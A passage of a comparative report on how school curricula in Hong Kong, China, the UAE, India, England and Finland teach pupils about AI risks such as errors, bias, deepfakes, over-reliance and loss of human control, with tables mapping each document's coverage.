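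The Bureau calls the framework "a reference and a guide" and sets no hours for it, but publicly funded schools must include digital education in their plans for 2026/27. The Bureau will inspect digital education in 2027/28 and is adding AI to the curriculum documents of individual subjects over the same two years. The Standard's *New blueprint to prevent AI over reliance among students* (2026) reported that Ray Cheung Chak-chung, a member of the council that compiled the Blueprint, said it was meant to standardise fragmented teaching.

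The Bureau's definition of digital education includes both learning about AI and using AI tools in any subject, so a school could show inspectors a lot of AI use but very little teaching about AI's risks.

### How the two designs cover the six risk types

Singapore's entries in this table are provisional, because a module title or a general aim doesn't settle which harms pupils study.

| Risk type | Singapore: Cyber Wellness | Singapore: coding, AI and computing courses | Hong Kong: 2023 module | Hong Kong: 2026 framework |
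|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | Checking online sources in general | Possible when pupils test prompts | Faulty training data; false chatbot answers | Hallucination and fact-checking |
| Bias and privacy | Online safety; AI bias not named | Possible in "Impact of Computing" | Biased hiring; data from phones | Both, at several ages |
| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | Scams, phishing and false information | Possible in A-level Computing | Absent from the ethics lesson | Deepfakes and misinformation |
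| Effects on the user | Balanced screen use; chatbots not named | Not named | Absent from the ethics lesson | Over-reliance |
| Effects on society | Not named | AI's influence on daily life | Four lessons on work and society | Jobs, energy and public services |
| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | Not named | Not named | Absent from the ethics lesson | Not named |

Singapore's curriculum is strongest on harms that involve pupils' own conduct or other people's bad intentions, which it revisits with every pupil over many years. But a pupil who never takes computing could leave school without learning why a model trained on skewed data makes skewed decisions. Hong Kong's module teaches this at about age 13, but in so few lessons that missing one week could mean missing much of the ethics content.

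The choice of subject also affects who teaches about AI. An ICT teacher can show a class how a classifier fails, while a CCE teacher is probably better placed to talk about a pupil who confides in a chatbot every night. Hong Kong's 2026 framework draws on both kinds of teacher by spreading AI across subjects, but this makes it less clear who is responsible, as with any cross-curricular competence.

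The framework does not cover loss of human control. The line that pupils should "retain the ultimate decision-making authority" refers to accepting or rejecting an AI answer in their own work. The framework mentions national security several times, mostly in connection with unlawful use and AI development, but none of these passages mentions weapons capable of mass casualties.

Singapore could close some of its gaps without adding much teaching time. Cyber Wellness already has compulsory lessons on scams and screen use, which could cover cloned voices and dependence on chatbots mostly through new examples. Bias would be harder to add there, because pupils need some idea of how a model learns from data before they can see where its bias comes from.

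## Curriculum documents in China, the United Arab Emirates and India

China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India were among the 11 countries where UNESCO found an AI curriculum in 2022. Since then, all three governments have moved towards teaching AI to every pupil or to much younger pupils. China's documents are the most detailed and treat national security and technological self-reliance as part of safety.

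In China, the Ministry of Education sets national standards and aims, but provinces and cities decide how many AI lessons pupils must have.

### China's 2022 standards

China's main national document is the Ministry of Education's *义务教育信息科技课程标准* (2022), the informatics standards for compulsory education (grades 1 to 9). Schools teach informatics as a separate course in grades 3 to 8. In grades 1, 2 and 9, they cover it within subjects such as Chinese, mathematics, and morality and law.

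AI has its own unit, "AI and Smart Society", in grades 7 to 9 (roughly ages 12 to 15). It is one of nine content units across the nine grades, and the Ministry sets no hours for it. One of its three parts is on ethics, safety and development. The unit has six content requirements, and two of them bear on risk:

- Pupils try out AI applications, learn about the "ethical and safety challenges" of AI, strengthen their own judgement and sense of responsibility, and learn to live well alongside AI.
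- Pupils learn what a smart society is, and why its safe development needs technology that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控).

The first requirement does not specify a challenge, so a teacher could meet it with a lesson on surveillance, job losses or false answers. The unit's introduction is a little more specific, since pupils are expected to understand the limits of what AI can do.

The teaching notes give worked examples of AI applications and of how AI makes predictions, but none for ethics. One example is face recognition at stations and service counters, which the notes describe as identifying people correctly. The notes don't suggest that teachers ask what happens when it fails.

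The sample exam question has a similar gap. It describes a car park that photographs each car, reads its number plate and lets the driver pay by phone. Pupils must pick out the step that uses AI, describe what the camera does and list the data the system collects. They do not have to say who should see that data or what happens if the system misreads a plate. The omission matters because provinces use the exam results for graduation from grade 9 and admission to the next stage of school. But the Ministry asks examiners to give weight to technology ethics and information security, so real papers may include such questions.

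Privacy and fraud are covered much more concretely, and from a younger age. In grades 1 and 2, teachers can explain online scams with a children's story about little rabbits or by comparing them to sweets from a stranger. Pupils learn to ask a parent or teacher before giving out personal information. By grades 7 to 9, they should be able to recognise online rumours. As in Singapore's Cyber Wellness lessons, this content is about life online in general and isn't linked to AI.

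A pupil's national curriculum may not include AI after grade 9. *Human-centred AI competency development* (Miao, 2026), a set of slides from a UNESCO specialist, shows two required informatics courses for grades 10 to 12, one on data and computing and the other on information systems and society. Pupils must also choose one of six further modules, which include "AI foundation".

### Two meanings of "controllable"

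The 2022 standards mention control many times, but never the loss of human control. The grade 5 and 6 unit "Process and Control" covers feedback in devices such as air conditioners, which measure a room's temperature and adjust their cooling. Pupils also learn that such systems can have safety problems, and that independent and controllable systems are important for solving them.

That phrase appears in five of the seven content units from grade 3 upwards. It refers to technology that China can develop and run without depending on other countries. The standards tie it to national security, and pupils should have an awareness of technological self-reliance by the end of grade 9. The Ministry therefore presents self-reliance as necessary for safety, both in the AI unit and in lessons on data and connected devices.

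The risk behind these lines is real, because a foreign supplier could withdraw a system that hospitals or power stations depend on, or use it to collect data. But a model built in China can invent facts or treat people unfairly just as a foreign one can. The lines are about which country controls the technology, and a pupil could learn them thoroughly without ever considering whether people can control it at all.

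The Chinese word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), according to a translator's note in the English version of the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025). An English summary that mentions "AI safety" in Chinese schools may therefore be describing lessons on data security.

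### The two national guides of 2025

In May 2025, the Ministry issued two guides, one on general AI education and one on the use of generative AI. People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025) describes a "tiered, progressive and spiraling" system, in which pupils return to topics in more depth as they get older.

Of the two, the general guide is closer to a curriculum. The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025) summarises the guide's goals under cognition, skills, thinking and values. Under values, primary and junior secondary pupils are expected to recognise AI's strategic role and evaluate the risk of misinformation from generative AI. The summary uses almost the same wording for both age groups, although the guide is supposed to set different goals for each, so one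 of the two entries may be a mistake.

In senior secondary school, the values goal is to promote social responsibility "by examining AI sovereignty within national tech strategies" and by balancing innovation against ethical risks. Pupils also study the social impact of generative AI, especially in areas such as smart cities and national security. The guide continues the approach of the 2022 standards and covers national control of AI alongside ethics. The added concern about misinformation is useful because it is much more specific than "ethical and safety challenges".

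The generative AI guide mostly sets rules for using AI tools. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it in class. Junior secondary pupils may explore the logic of generated content "to a moderate extent", and senior secondary pupils may bring technical principles into their enquiries.

Some of the advice to pupils would still make good lesson content. They should:

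- consult good textbooks or authoritative sources before turning to generative AI for information
- keep personal information out of AI tools
- avoid overusing AI in creative or personal work, where they could lose their own thoughts and perspective
- avoid copying AI output into homework, and never use AI to cheat.

However, a pupil who follows the first rule without an explanation may not know that chatbots invent facts, and so may not recognise the same problem in an AI summary at the top of a search page.

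The guide discusses bias only for school administrators, not in its section for pupils. It advises administrators to avoid biased training data that could marginalise minority groups, and algorithms that misjudge disadvantaged communities.

The guide lists confiding in an AI assistant about anxiety, with teachers and parents supervising, as a way to improve pupils' mental health. It warns parents that over-reliance on technology could leave children's emotional needs unmet, but omits this risk from the list of cautions for pupils, who are the most exposed to it.

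In this guide too, the Chinese Ministry of Education presents generative AI in schools as a response to the national strategy of self-reliance in science and technology. The guide's principle of "safety and controllability" covers data security, ethical review and the supervision of content, but again does not cover systems that resist correction.

### Minimum hours in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou

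In *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), the Ministry set a target of making AI education "basically universal" by 2030. In its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), written with four other government bodies, it promised to guide local authorities in developing AI curriculum guidelines and to clarify class hours for each stage of education. Several places had already set minimum class hours.

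| Place | Grades | Minimum AI lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | All | 8 a year |
| Guangdong province | 1–4 | 6 a year |
| Guangdong province | 5–9 | 10 a year |
| Guangdong province | 10–11 | 1 every two weeks |
| Guangzhou, Guangdong's capital | 1–2 | 3 a term |
| Guangzhou | 3–8 | 1 every two weeks |
| Hangzhou | All | 10 a year |

Beijing's minimum of eight hours of AI teaching is well established. Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025) reported it from the city's work plan in March 2025, and Yang's *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (2025) reported it from the curriculum outline that followed in June. These are class hours, which usually last 40 to 45 minutes in China, so the requirement comes to between five and six hours of teaching time.

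The rule is also in force. *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025) reports that Beijing was the first provincial-level region to make AI education compulsory for primary and secondary pupils. More than 1,400 schools with 1.83 million pupils began the courses in autumn 2025, according to *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (Wu, 2025), which also gives Hangzhou's minimum of 10.

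Guangzhou's measures for 2025–2027 ask for one AI lesson every two weeks, or about 16 to 20 a year. The minimum in Guangdong, its province, is 6 a year in grades 3 and 4 and 10 in grades 5 to 8, according to the Australian Department of Education.

Over the nine compulsory grades, the minimum number of AI lessons adds up to 72 in Beijing, 74 in Guangdong and 90 in Hangzhou. The national plan for those grades has 9,522 lessons, so the required minimum is less than 1% of schooling in all three places.

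Even these lessons need not be new. Beijing and Guangdong let schools teach AI as a separate course or within subjects such as informatics and science, so a school could count some of the AI lessons it already gives in grades 7 and 8 under the 2022 standards. Using AI might also count as learning about it. Guangzhou asks for at least one cross-subject project each term in grades 10 and 11 in which pupils apply AI technology, and pupils may learn nothing about AI's faults from such a project.

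### The share for ethics in Beijing

Yang lists ethics and social responsibility as one of three areas in Beijing's AI curriculum. In the more detailed table that Miao presents, "AI Ethics and Societies" is one of four strands and appears at every stage. If a school divided its eight yearly lessons evenly among the strands, pupils would spend two lessons a year on ethics, or 18 by the end of grade 9. That would be three times the six lessons in Hong Kong's junior secondary module, but over nine years rather than three.

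Miao's table doesn't list hours, so an even split is only an assumption. Its topic titles are also broad, and only "Data security" points to a particular kind of harm. The two topics in the ethics strand are "AI and humanity" and "AI and societies" in every grade from 1 to 9, then "Data security" and "Social impact of AI" in grades 10 to 12.

*北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* (黄 and 李, 2025), a report on the new courses, describes a practical lesson at a Beijing school in which fifth-graders make faces at a camera and watch AI label them happy, surprised or angry. The teacher also guides them in using AI safely. The activity would suit a discussion of privacy and errors, since the software has to record the students' faces and can mislabel their expressions. The report doesn't mention whether the class discussed either.

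The city has published 160 sets of teaching resources, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and a worksheet. With so few lessons a year, many teachers will probably rely heavily on these resources, so their content may matter more to pupils than the outline does.

### How China's documents cover the six risk types

| Risk type | 2022 standards | 2025 general AI guide, as the Australian Department of Education summarises it | 2025 generative AI guide: advice to pupils |
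|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | Limits of AI and of algorithms | Misinformation from generative AI | Consult reliable sources first |
| Bias and privacy | Privacy at every stage; bias not named | Not named | Privacy; bias only in advice to administrators |
| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | Online scams and rumours, not linked to AI | Misinformation, if someone spreads it on purpose | Cheating and copyright |
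| Effects on the user | Screen time and eyesight | Not named | Loss of independent thought |
| Effects on society | AI's influence on society, with no harm named | Social impact, including national security | Not named |
| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Bias is the most striking omission from the 2022 standards. They already teach pupils that machine learning depends on data, so a teacher would need to add little to explain why unrepresentative data leads to unfair results. Hong Kong's module, published a year later for pupils of about the same age, includes this explanation.

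### The AI subject in the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the UAE government announced that AI would become a subject in all government schools, from kindergarten to grade 12, starting in the 2025–26 school year. The subject covers seven areas: foundational concepts, data and algorithms, software use, ethical awareness, real-world applications, innovation and project design, and policies and community engagement. Schools teach it within the existing Computing, Creative Design and Innovation subject, so it did not need extra timetable hours.

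Ethical awareness is one of seven areas, but its share of lessons is hard to infer from that, because the areas are unlikely to get equal time and some risk content could also fall under policies and community engagement. The government's outline names one specific risk, bias, which pupils in the middle grades are to learn about while they design and evaluate their own AI systems. Teaching about bias through this kind of practical work is promising, as in Hong Kong's exercise with cats and dogs.

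The other five risk types are harder to match to the UAE's seven areas. "Ethical awareness" could include privacy, deepfakes or dependence on chatbots, but the heading alone doesn't require teachers to cover any of them. None of the areas refers to loss of human control. National security and self-reliance are also missing, whereas China's standards present them as part of AI safety.

### India's AI elective and the plan for younger classes

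India has many school boards, and the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) is the main national one. The CBSE introduced AI as an elective in class 9 in 2019 and then extended it to classes 10 to 12. It also offers schools a 15-hour AI module for classes 6 to 8. Pupils in CBSE schools can still finish school without studying AI, and schools that belong to state boards don't have to follow the CBSE syllabus.

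The CBSE's AI elective includes ethics from the first year. In class 9, ethics shares a unit with an introduction to AI and the stages of an AI project, so it is hard to tell how much of the course is about ethics. The ethics content is mainly about bias and data privacy, but it also covers unequal access to AI. Class 11 has a separate unit called "AI Ethics and Values". These topics concern fairness to people and don't include national security as a form of AI safety.

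In October 2025, India's Ministry of Education announced a much broader plan to teach AI and computational thinking from class 3, at about age 8, starting in the 2026–27 school year. The Ministry presented AI as a basic skill for every child and spoke of "AI for Public Good", a phrase that suggests benefits more than harms. The announcement included no learning outcomes on risk, and the CBSE still had to develop the curriculum.

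## England's current curriculum and the 2026 draft

England's national curriculum divides schooling from age 5 to 16 into four key stages. Each subject has a programme of study that sets out what schools must teach. Computing has been compulsory at every stage since 2014, which gives England an obvious place to teach about AI risks. But the current computing programme predates today's chatbots and does not mention AI. On 30 November 2026, the Department for Education published a draft replacement that covers AI, to be taught from September 2028.

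### The computing programme in force since 2014

The computing section of *National curriculum in England* (2013) has only 25 points of content for 11 years of schooling. Most are about programming and how computers work. Each key stage also has a point or two on safety or on judging digital content, which is the closest the section comes to covering AI risks.

| Key stage | Usual ages | Closest wording to AI risk content | Nearest risk type |
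|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–7 | "keeping personal information private" | Bias and privacy |
| 2 | 7–11 | "be discerning in evaluating digital content" | Errors and limits, or misuse |
| 3 | 11–14 | "protecting their online identity and privacy" | Bias and privacy, or misuse |
| 4 | 14–16 | "understand how changes in technology affect safety" | None specified |

A teacher could use any of these lines to teach about AI. At key stage 2, for example, pupils should also "appreciate how results are selected and ranked" by search engines, and a teacher could extend this to the AI summaries that now appear above the results. The key stage 4 line is the least dated because it refers to changes in technology without listing them. It is also the vaguest, so a school could meet it without covering AI, for example with a lesson on passwords.

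A keyword search would wrongly pick out several phrases as being about AI. The introduction refers to "natural and artificial systems", which does not mean AI in particular. Pupils in key stage 2 write programs for "controlling or simulating physical systems", which means making a device such as a motor or a light do what they want. They also learn to "detect and correct errors in algorithms and programs", which refers to ordinary bugs.

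The 2013 curriculum teaches pupils from key stage 1 that programs follow "precise and unambiguous instructions". That is true of the code that runs a chatbot, but the chatbot's answers depend mainly on patterns it learned from data, which no programmer wrote. When it invents a fact, there may be no bug in the code. A pupil who has learned only the 2013 curriculum could reasonably assume that a wrong answer from a computer means something is broken.

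The programme is a minimum, so schools can teach more about AI now, but they have little official reason to hurry. *Back to school 2026*, advice for the current school year from a provider of computing lesson plans, says that Teach Computing's existing lessons still meet every requirement and that small adjustments will usually work better than a redesign. This is sensible advice for busy teachers, but it means many schools will probably wait for the new curriculum before they change much.

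### Citizenship, relationships and health lessons

Citizenship is currently compulsory only in secondary school. The programme of study, also from 2013, covers Parliament, elections, the courts, human rights and personal finance. It doesn't mention AI or misinformation, though lessons on rights or the role of a free press could include both.

The clearest requirements on AI are in relationships, sex and health education. In July 2025, the Department for Education published revised statutory guidance on the subject for schools to follow from 1 September 2026. Secondary pupils are to learn that AI chatbots can create false intimacy or give harmful advice. They are also to learn that some of what they see on social media is fake or made with AI, and that keeping or forwarding a sexual image of someone under 18 is a crime even if AI generated it.

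"Statutory guidance" falls between the categories of statutory text and guidance. Schools must by law take it into account and need a good reason to depart from it, but it isn't as strict as a programme of study.

As in Singapore, pupils in England learn about the personal harms of AI in lessons on conduct and wellbeing. Those lessons are poorly suited to explaining why a chatbot gives bad advice, because that requires some knowledge of how a model learns, which the computing programme doesn't teach.

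### Which schools have to follow the curriculum

Maintained schools, which local authorities oversee, must follow the national curriculum. Academies, which central government funds directly, and private schools don't have to. Most secondary schools in England are academies. Many of them choose to teach the national curriculum, but even detailed content on AI would currently be optional for most secondary schools.

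The government said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *ICT*, that it was legislating to end the exemption by making academies teach the reformed curriculum alongside maintained schools. This change could matter as much as the draft's wording for AI risk content at secondary level. Private schools would remain exempt.

The relationships guidance has the most specific AI content of the texts in force. It also has the widest reach, because it already applies to academies.

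### The 2025 review and the government's response

The present curriculum came out of a review in the early 2010s. In July 2024 the Labour government announced a new review, chaired by Becky Francis, chief executive of the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research on teaching. The panel published its final report on 5 November 2025, according to the Commons Library's *The school curriculum in England* (2025).

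The Curriculum and Assessment Review found the computing curriculum too narrow and unclear about digital literacy. It also found that pupils needed a stronger grounding in data and AI, according to Computing at School's *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* (2026). Teachers in workshops for the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *What students and teachers in England want from a computing curriculum* asked more specifically for lessons on bias, training data and the limits of AI.

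The government accepted the relevant recommendations. Teach Computing lists its main promises on computing:

- a programme of study that balances computer science with digital literacy, so that pupils understand how technology such as AI works and how to use it safely
- a broader GCSE in computing in place of the present one in computer science (GCSEs are the exams that pupils take at about 16)
- work on a possible new qualification in data science and AI for pupils over 16.

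The government also decided that computing would be the main subject for teaching digital literacy, and that other subjects would have to align with it. This partly solves a common problem with skills taught across several subjects, which is that no subject is clearly responsible for them. If the computing teacher explains how a recommendation algorithm works, a citizenship teacher can build on that when the class discusses elections. The computing lesson would have to come first, and schools would have to arrange that themselves.

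Citizenship was the other subject to gain a larger place in the curriculum. BCS's *Reformed school curriculum will feature AI*, a reaction from the professional body for computing, reported that citizenship would become compulsory and would cover media literacy, financial literacy, law and rights, democracy and government, and climate education. The list did not name AI, which would be covered under media literacy as one of several sources of false or misleading content.

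In February 2026, the Department for Education asked the education team at BCS to lead drafting of the computing curriculum and related qualifications. BCS had given evidence to the review and welcomed its findings, so its support for the reform is not independent.

### What the draft says about AI

The government first planned to consult on the new programmes of study in summer 2026, but the draft came out at the end of November. *The draft national curriculum in England* (Department for Education, 2026) covers every national curriculum subject and presents them in a prototype online tool.

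In its announcement *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026), the Department for Education says pupils are to understand the "opportunities and risks" of new technologies. The new content includes spotting misinformation, understanding bias, and recognising how algorithms and AI-generated content shape the information pupils encounter. It runs through all four key stages, starting with misleading content in primary school and moving on to bias in secondary.

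| Stage | Usual ages | Content on technology risks, as the government describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Key stages 1 and 2 | 5–11 | Recognising misleading content |
| Key stages 3 and 4 | 11–16 | Understanding bias |
| Age not stated in the announcement | 5–16 | How algorithms and AI-generated content shape information |

The age at which pupils first learn about AI is therefore uncertain. Woollacott (2026), in *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, reports that pupils will learn about algorithms and AI-generated content in secondary school, and that those as young as five will learn to spot misinformation. These early lessons could use a fake photograph made with AI, but they could also use an advert or a rumour. On Woollacott's account, a school could leave AI until pupils are 11. Many pupils will have used chatbots by then, if children in England use them as much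 as those in South Korea do.

"Understanding bias" is ambiguous too. In media literacy lessons, bias usually means that a newspaper or website favours one side, while in AI lessons it means that a system treats some groups worse than others. The government's announcement puts the word between misinformation and algorithms, which suggests the first meaning at least as much as the second. A pupil could learn to spot a slanted article without learning anything about skewed training data.

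The part about algorithms is the most promising. It extends the 2013 curriculum's line on how search results are "selected and ranked" to AI-generated content and, apparently, to older pupils. Teachers can also check whether pupils have learned it, for example by asking them to explain why two people see different videos in the same app.

### What moves between subjects

The 2013 curriculum put nearly all its content on digital technology into computing. The draft spreads digital and media literacy across several subjects, "from English to computing and citizenship". English lessons are a natural place to ask who wrote a text and whether to trust it. Chatbots make those questions harder to answer, because fluent writing no longer suggests that a knowledgeable person wrote it.

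In the draft computing curriculum, digital literacy and creative making have their own strand, next to programming, algorithms and systems, according to Digital Schoolhouse's reaction in *The Playful Classroom* (Gareth, 2026). Digital Schoolhouse, a computing education programme at Ukie, the trade body for the UK games industry, says pupils also learn what AI is and how it works. If the draft explains AI in the technical strands and covers its risks in the digital literacy strand, teachers will have to connect the two, as Hong Kong's image classifier exercise does.

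Some technical content may move from computing to mathematics. Pupils now learn about binary numbers, the zeros and ones in which computers store data, in key stage 3 computing. The Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026) lists binary notation among the additions to mathematics. If computing teachers no longer have to cover it, they will have a little more time, though that time is not reserved for AI.

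The Department also promises to slim down an "overloaded curriculum" so that teachers can cover topics in more depth. This could help pupils learn about AI risks, which requires discussion and practical work more than a long list of facts. But it could also weaken that teaching if the drafters kept the text short by using broad phrases. Under the short 2013 programme, for example, a school can satisfy most of the safety lines without covering anything that pupils find difficult.

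### What compulsory primary citizenship adds

Primary schools can currently choose whether to teach citizenship. The draft makes it statutory in both primary and secondary school. The Department's main aims for the subject are for children to understand their community and British values, and to be able to discuss issues respectfully and understand different points of view.

None of these aims is about AI, so the new subject would contribute to teaching about AI risks through media literacy. Teachers of young children would have a second required subject in which to cover misleading content, this one about people and society. Nine-year-olds might learn in computing that a picture is fake, and in citizenship they could discuss why someone would make it and who gets hurt, which is useful preparation for deepfakes.

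Primary schools also have a practical advantage in teaching material that runs across English, computing and citizenship. One teacher usually takes a class for nearly every subject, so it is clear who is responsible for that material.

The main difficulty is likely to be lack of time. Citizenship will have to cover democracy, law, money and climate change as well as media literacy. These are large topics, so a teacher with one short lesson a week could spend very little of the year on misleading content, and even less on misleading content from AI.

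### How the texts cover the six risk types

The table's entries for the draft are provisional because they are based on the government's announcement, which is far shorter than the programmes of study and may leave out harms that they name. The last column covers the proposed GCSE as *A new focus on data in GCSEs* (Zhang, 2026) describes it.

| Risk type | 2013 computing programme | 2026 draft, as the government describes it | Proposed GCSE, Data Analysis route |
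|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and limits | Judging digital content; AI not named | Misleading content | Validity and reliability of results |
| Bias and privacy | Privacy in three of the four key stages; bias not named | Bias, possibly in the media sense | Bias in data |
| Misuse such as deepfakes and fraud | Reporting harmful content and contact | Misinformation; AI-generated content | Not named |
| Effects on the user | Not named | Not named | Not named |
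| Effects on society | Not named | How algorithms shape information | Not named |
| Loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Nearly all the risks the government describes concern whether information is true, whether it is slanted, and what determines who sees it. This improves on the 2013 curriculum and covers what pupils meet most often. It leaves out decisions that AI systems make about people, such as those on loans or jobs, unless "understanding bias" turns out to include them.

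The announcement also does not mention dependence on chatbots. This matters less than it would in most countries, because the relationships guidance already covers false intimacy. But neither text clearly covers a different kind of dependence, in which a pupil can no longer plan an essay without a chatbot.

Neither the 2013 programme nor the government's description of the draft mentions loss of human control. If the new programmes of study use the word "control", it may refer only to pupils controlling a device, as it did in 2013.

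### The new computing GCSE

Several news reports described the reform as introducing an "AI GCSE", which conflates two separate proposals. The first is a broader computing GCSE that includes some AI. The second is a set of new vocational GCSEs, with data and AI among the "indicative areas". The vocational plan is at a much earlier stage, and both courses would be optional.

In the computing GCSE, all students would study a common core and then one of two routes, Digital Creativity or Data Analysis. The government says the whole course would combine programming and computer science with practical skills in data, AI and creating digital products. Zhang reports that students on the Data Analysis route would prepare and process data, use statistical techniques, present their results, and evaluate them for validity, bias and reliability.

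This route would prepare students well to understand AI errors, because a student who has seen an unrepresentative sample produce a wrong answer can readily see how the same thing happens to a model. But the route covers data analysis in general, and a student could learn to evaluate a survey without applying the idea to an AI system. Students who choose Digital Creativity could learn about bias only from the core content. AI risk content would therefore have to be in the core for every student who takes the GCSE to learn it.

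Ofqual, England's exams regulator, proposes in *Part 2* (2026) to assess the course only by exams, which would last three and a half hours in total and use a single set of papers for students of all abilities. The exams would include a compulsory on-screen test of practical skills (Ofqual, 2026). This test could include a task in which students find the fault in a small model's training data. Programming and spreadsheet tasks are easier to set and mark, though, and a task on AI errors would need course content that requires it.

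Even a very good GCSE would reach only a minority of pupils. About two-thirds of schools offer the current GCSE in computer science. Girls make up about 23% of those who take it, and only about 5% of girls who took GCSEs last year took this one, according to Gareth. If girls are half of all GCSE pupils, these figures imply that about one pupil in nine takes the subject. *GCSE computing entries drop by 10,000 in two years* (Kenney, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 fewer students sat the exam in 2026 than in 2024.

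A broader course may attract more students, and the government is also proposing changes to Progress 8, its main measure of secondary schools' exam results, to give pupils a freer choice of subjects. Still, the programmes of study for key stages 1 to 3 matter much more for AI risk content, because all pupils in the schools that follow them study computing and citizenship up to age 14. (UK exam specifications are a separate source of AI content, which researchers have mapped.)

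### First reactions

The first computing and data organisations to respond welcomed the draft, and each praised the part closest to its own work. Digital Schoolhouse, which is based in the games industry, praised its digital creativity content and told teachers that many of them may find little new in it. It called the draft's approach to explaining AI "sensible" but did not discuss AI's risks.

Writing for Physical Sciences Data Infrastructure, a UK body that helps researchers share and find data, Zhang was most excited about the Data Analysis route and called the result close to a "GCSE in Data". The piece comes closest to discussing risk when Simon Coles, a chemist who directs the organisation, argues that people need to be more critical of statements about what "the data tells us", and that early education is crucial to this. The same habit would help pupils question confident answers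 from a chatbot.

These reactions came within three days of publication. They are useful for information about the draft's structure but weak evidence on whether its AI risk content is good enough, since neither organisation set out to assess that.

### The timetable, and what could still change

The draft is not yet binding. The Department for Education's consultation on it, *Education for all* (2026), is open until 11:59pm on 7 February 2027, and anyone may answer some or all of the questions. It covers the programmes of study for all subjects and the content of the first group of GCSEs, including computing. Ministers could add, cut or reword any line on AI before they publish the final text.

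| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Final report of the Curriculum and Assessment Review |
| 30 November 2026 | Draft curriculum and GCSE proposals published |
| 7 February 2027 | Consultation on the curriculum closes |
| Summer 2027 | Final curriculum due |
| September 2028 | First teaching of the new curriculum |
| September 2029 | First teaching of the new computing GCSE |

Schools would have about a year between the final text and the first lessons, which is little time to train teachers in material that many of them never studied. Zhang notes that schools will need support with the GCSE in particular. The first students to start the new GCSE, at about 14, would have studied the new curriculum for only one year. If the course takes the usual two years, they would sit its exams in summer 2031.

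England's present programme will be 14 years old when schools replace it in September 2028, almost six years after ChatGPT became available. South Korea's curriculum also dated quickly, but its six-year cycle gives the Ministry there a fairly early chance to correct it. If England's next programme lasts as long as the present one, what schools must teach about AI in 2042 will still depend on the wording ministers settle on in 2027. A requirement to explain why a system trained on data can be wrong, and how to check it, would probably date more slowly than a list of today's AI products.

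## Curriculum documents in Finland and Australia

England plans to make computing the main subject for digital literacy, with other subjects building on it. Finland's compulsory schools have no computing subject, so all teachers share responsibility for pupils' digital skills. Australia has one, Digital Technologies, but also expects every subject to contribute to digital literacy and ethics. In both countries, AI risks can be part of every subject without any timetabled lesson set aside for them.

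### Finland's core curriculum and its local versions

Finnish comprehensive school runs from grade 1 to grade 9, roughly ages 7 to 16. The Finnish National Agency for Education (Opetushallitus) sets the aims and core content of every subject in a national core curriculum, which dates from 2014. The Basic Education Act gives the agency this power, according to the government bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi perusopetuslain muuttamisesta* (Suomen hallitus, 2026), so the core curriculum is statutory. Municipalities and other bodies that run schools write local curricula based on it.

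Local authorities can add their own content, but for some changes they mostly copy the national text. In 2026, the northern municipalities of Kemi, Tornio, Keminmaa and Simo worked together on an update about extra teaching for pupils who have just left preparatory classes. The Agency published the national text in March, and the municipalities copied its wording into their curricula, according to Keminmaa's *Muutos perusopetuksen opetussuunnitelman perusteisiin 2014* (2026). They recorded their own decisions in a separate section.

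Although the core curriculum dates from 2014, the Agency can amend it fairly easily. Opetushallitus' *Muutosmääräys/Perusopetuksen opetussuunnitelman perusteiden 2014 muuttaminen* (2025), a binding order the Agency issued on 17 December 2025, changed the chapters on the purpose of basic education and on school culture. Local curricula had to reflect the changes by 1 August 2026, less than eight months later. The order probably concerns exercise, since Demokraatti's *Kympille kansalliset kriteerit, vasta vitonen pelastaa tuplaamiselta* (2026) reports that schools must now give all pupils a chance to be active during the day. The Agency had also revised the rules on assessing pupils in 2020 and 2025, and it could have added a line on AI in the same way.

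### Multiliteracy and digital competence

The core curriculum contains seven cross-curricular competences, labelled L1 to L7. Each one combines knowledge, skills, values, attitudes and the will to use them. Two are especially relevant to AI:

- Multiliteracy (L4) is the ability to interpret, produce and judge texts of many kinds, including pictures and video.
- Competence in information and communication technology (L5) covers practical skills, safe and responsible use, finding information, and communicating with others.

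The Finnish National Agency for Education (2025) describes multiliteracy and digital competence as "integrated in all subjects", from mathematics to home economics. Its list of about 20 subjects does not include computing. Pupils learn programming mainly in mathematics and crafts.

In Finland, media literacy falls largely under multiliteracy, but some subjects cover it more specifically. *Media literacy and safe use of new media*, from the EU's education agency, EACEA, lists Finnish and literature, visual arts, social studies, history and health education. Schools also teach media literacy in multidisciplinary modules, which are projects that combine several subjects.

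The 2014 text, which the Agency wrote eight years before ChatGPT, appears not to name AI, and Finnish supporters of AI teaching don't cite any line that does. *Tekoälylukutaidon osaamiskuvaukset 2.0*, a set of AI literacy descriptions from the Finnish fact-checking organisation Faktabaari, instead argues that AI literacy is already part of the curriculum because L1 to L7 cover critical thinking and multiliteracy.

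That reading of the competences is reasonable, but it would fit almost any new technology. A school that teaches pupils to question newspaper photographs has developed their multiliteracy, and L4 doesn't require it to mention that a chatbot can invent a source. Faktabaari also cites the EU's AI Act, but the Act's AI literacy duty is aimed at organisations that provide or use AI systems, so it doesn't list what schools should teach.

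### What the New Literacies programme added

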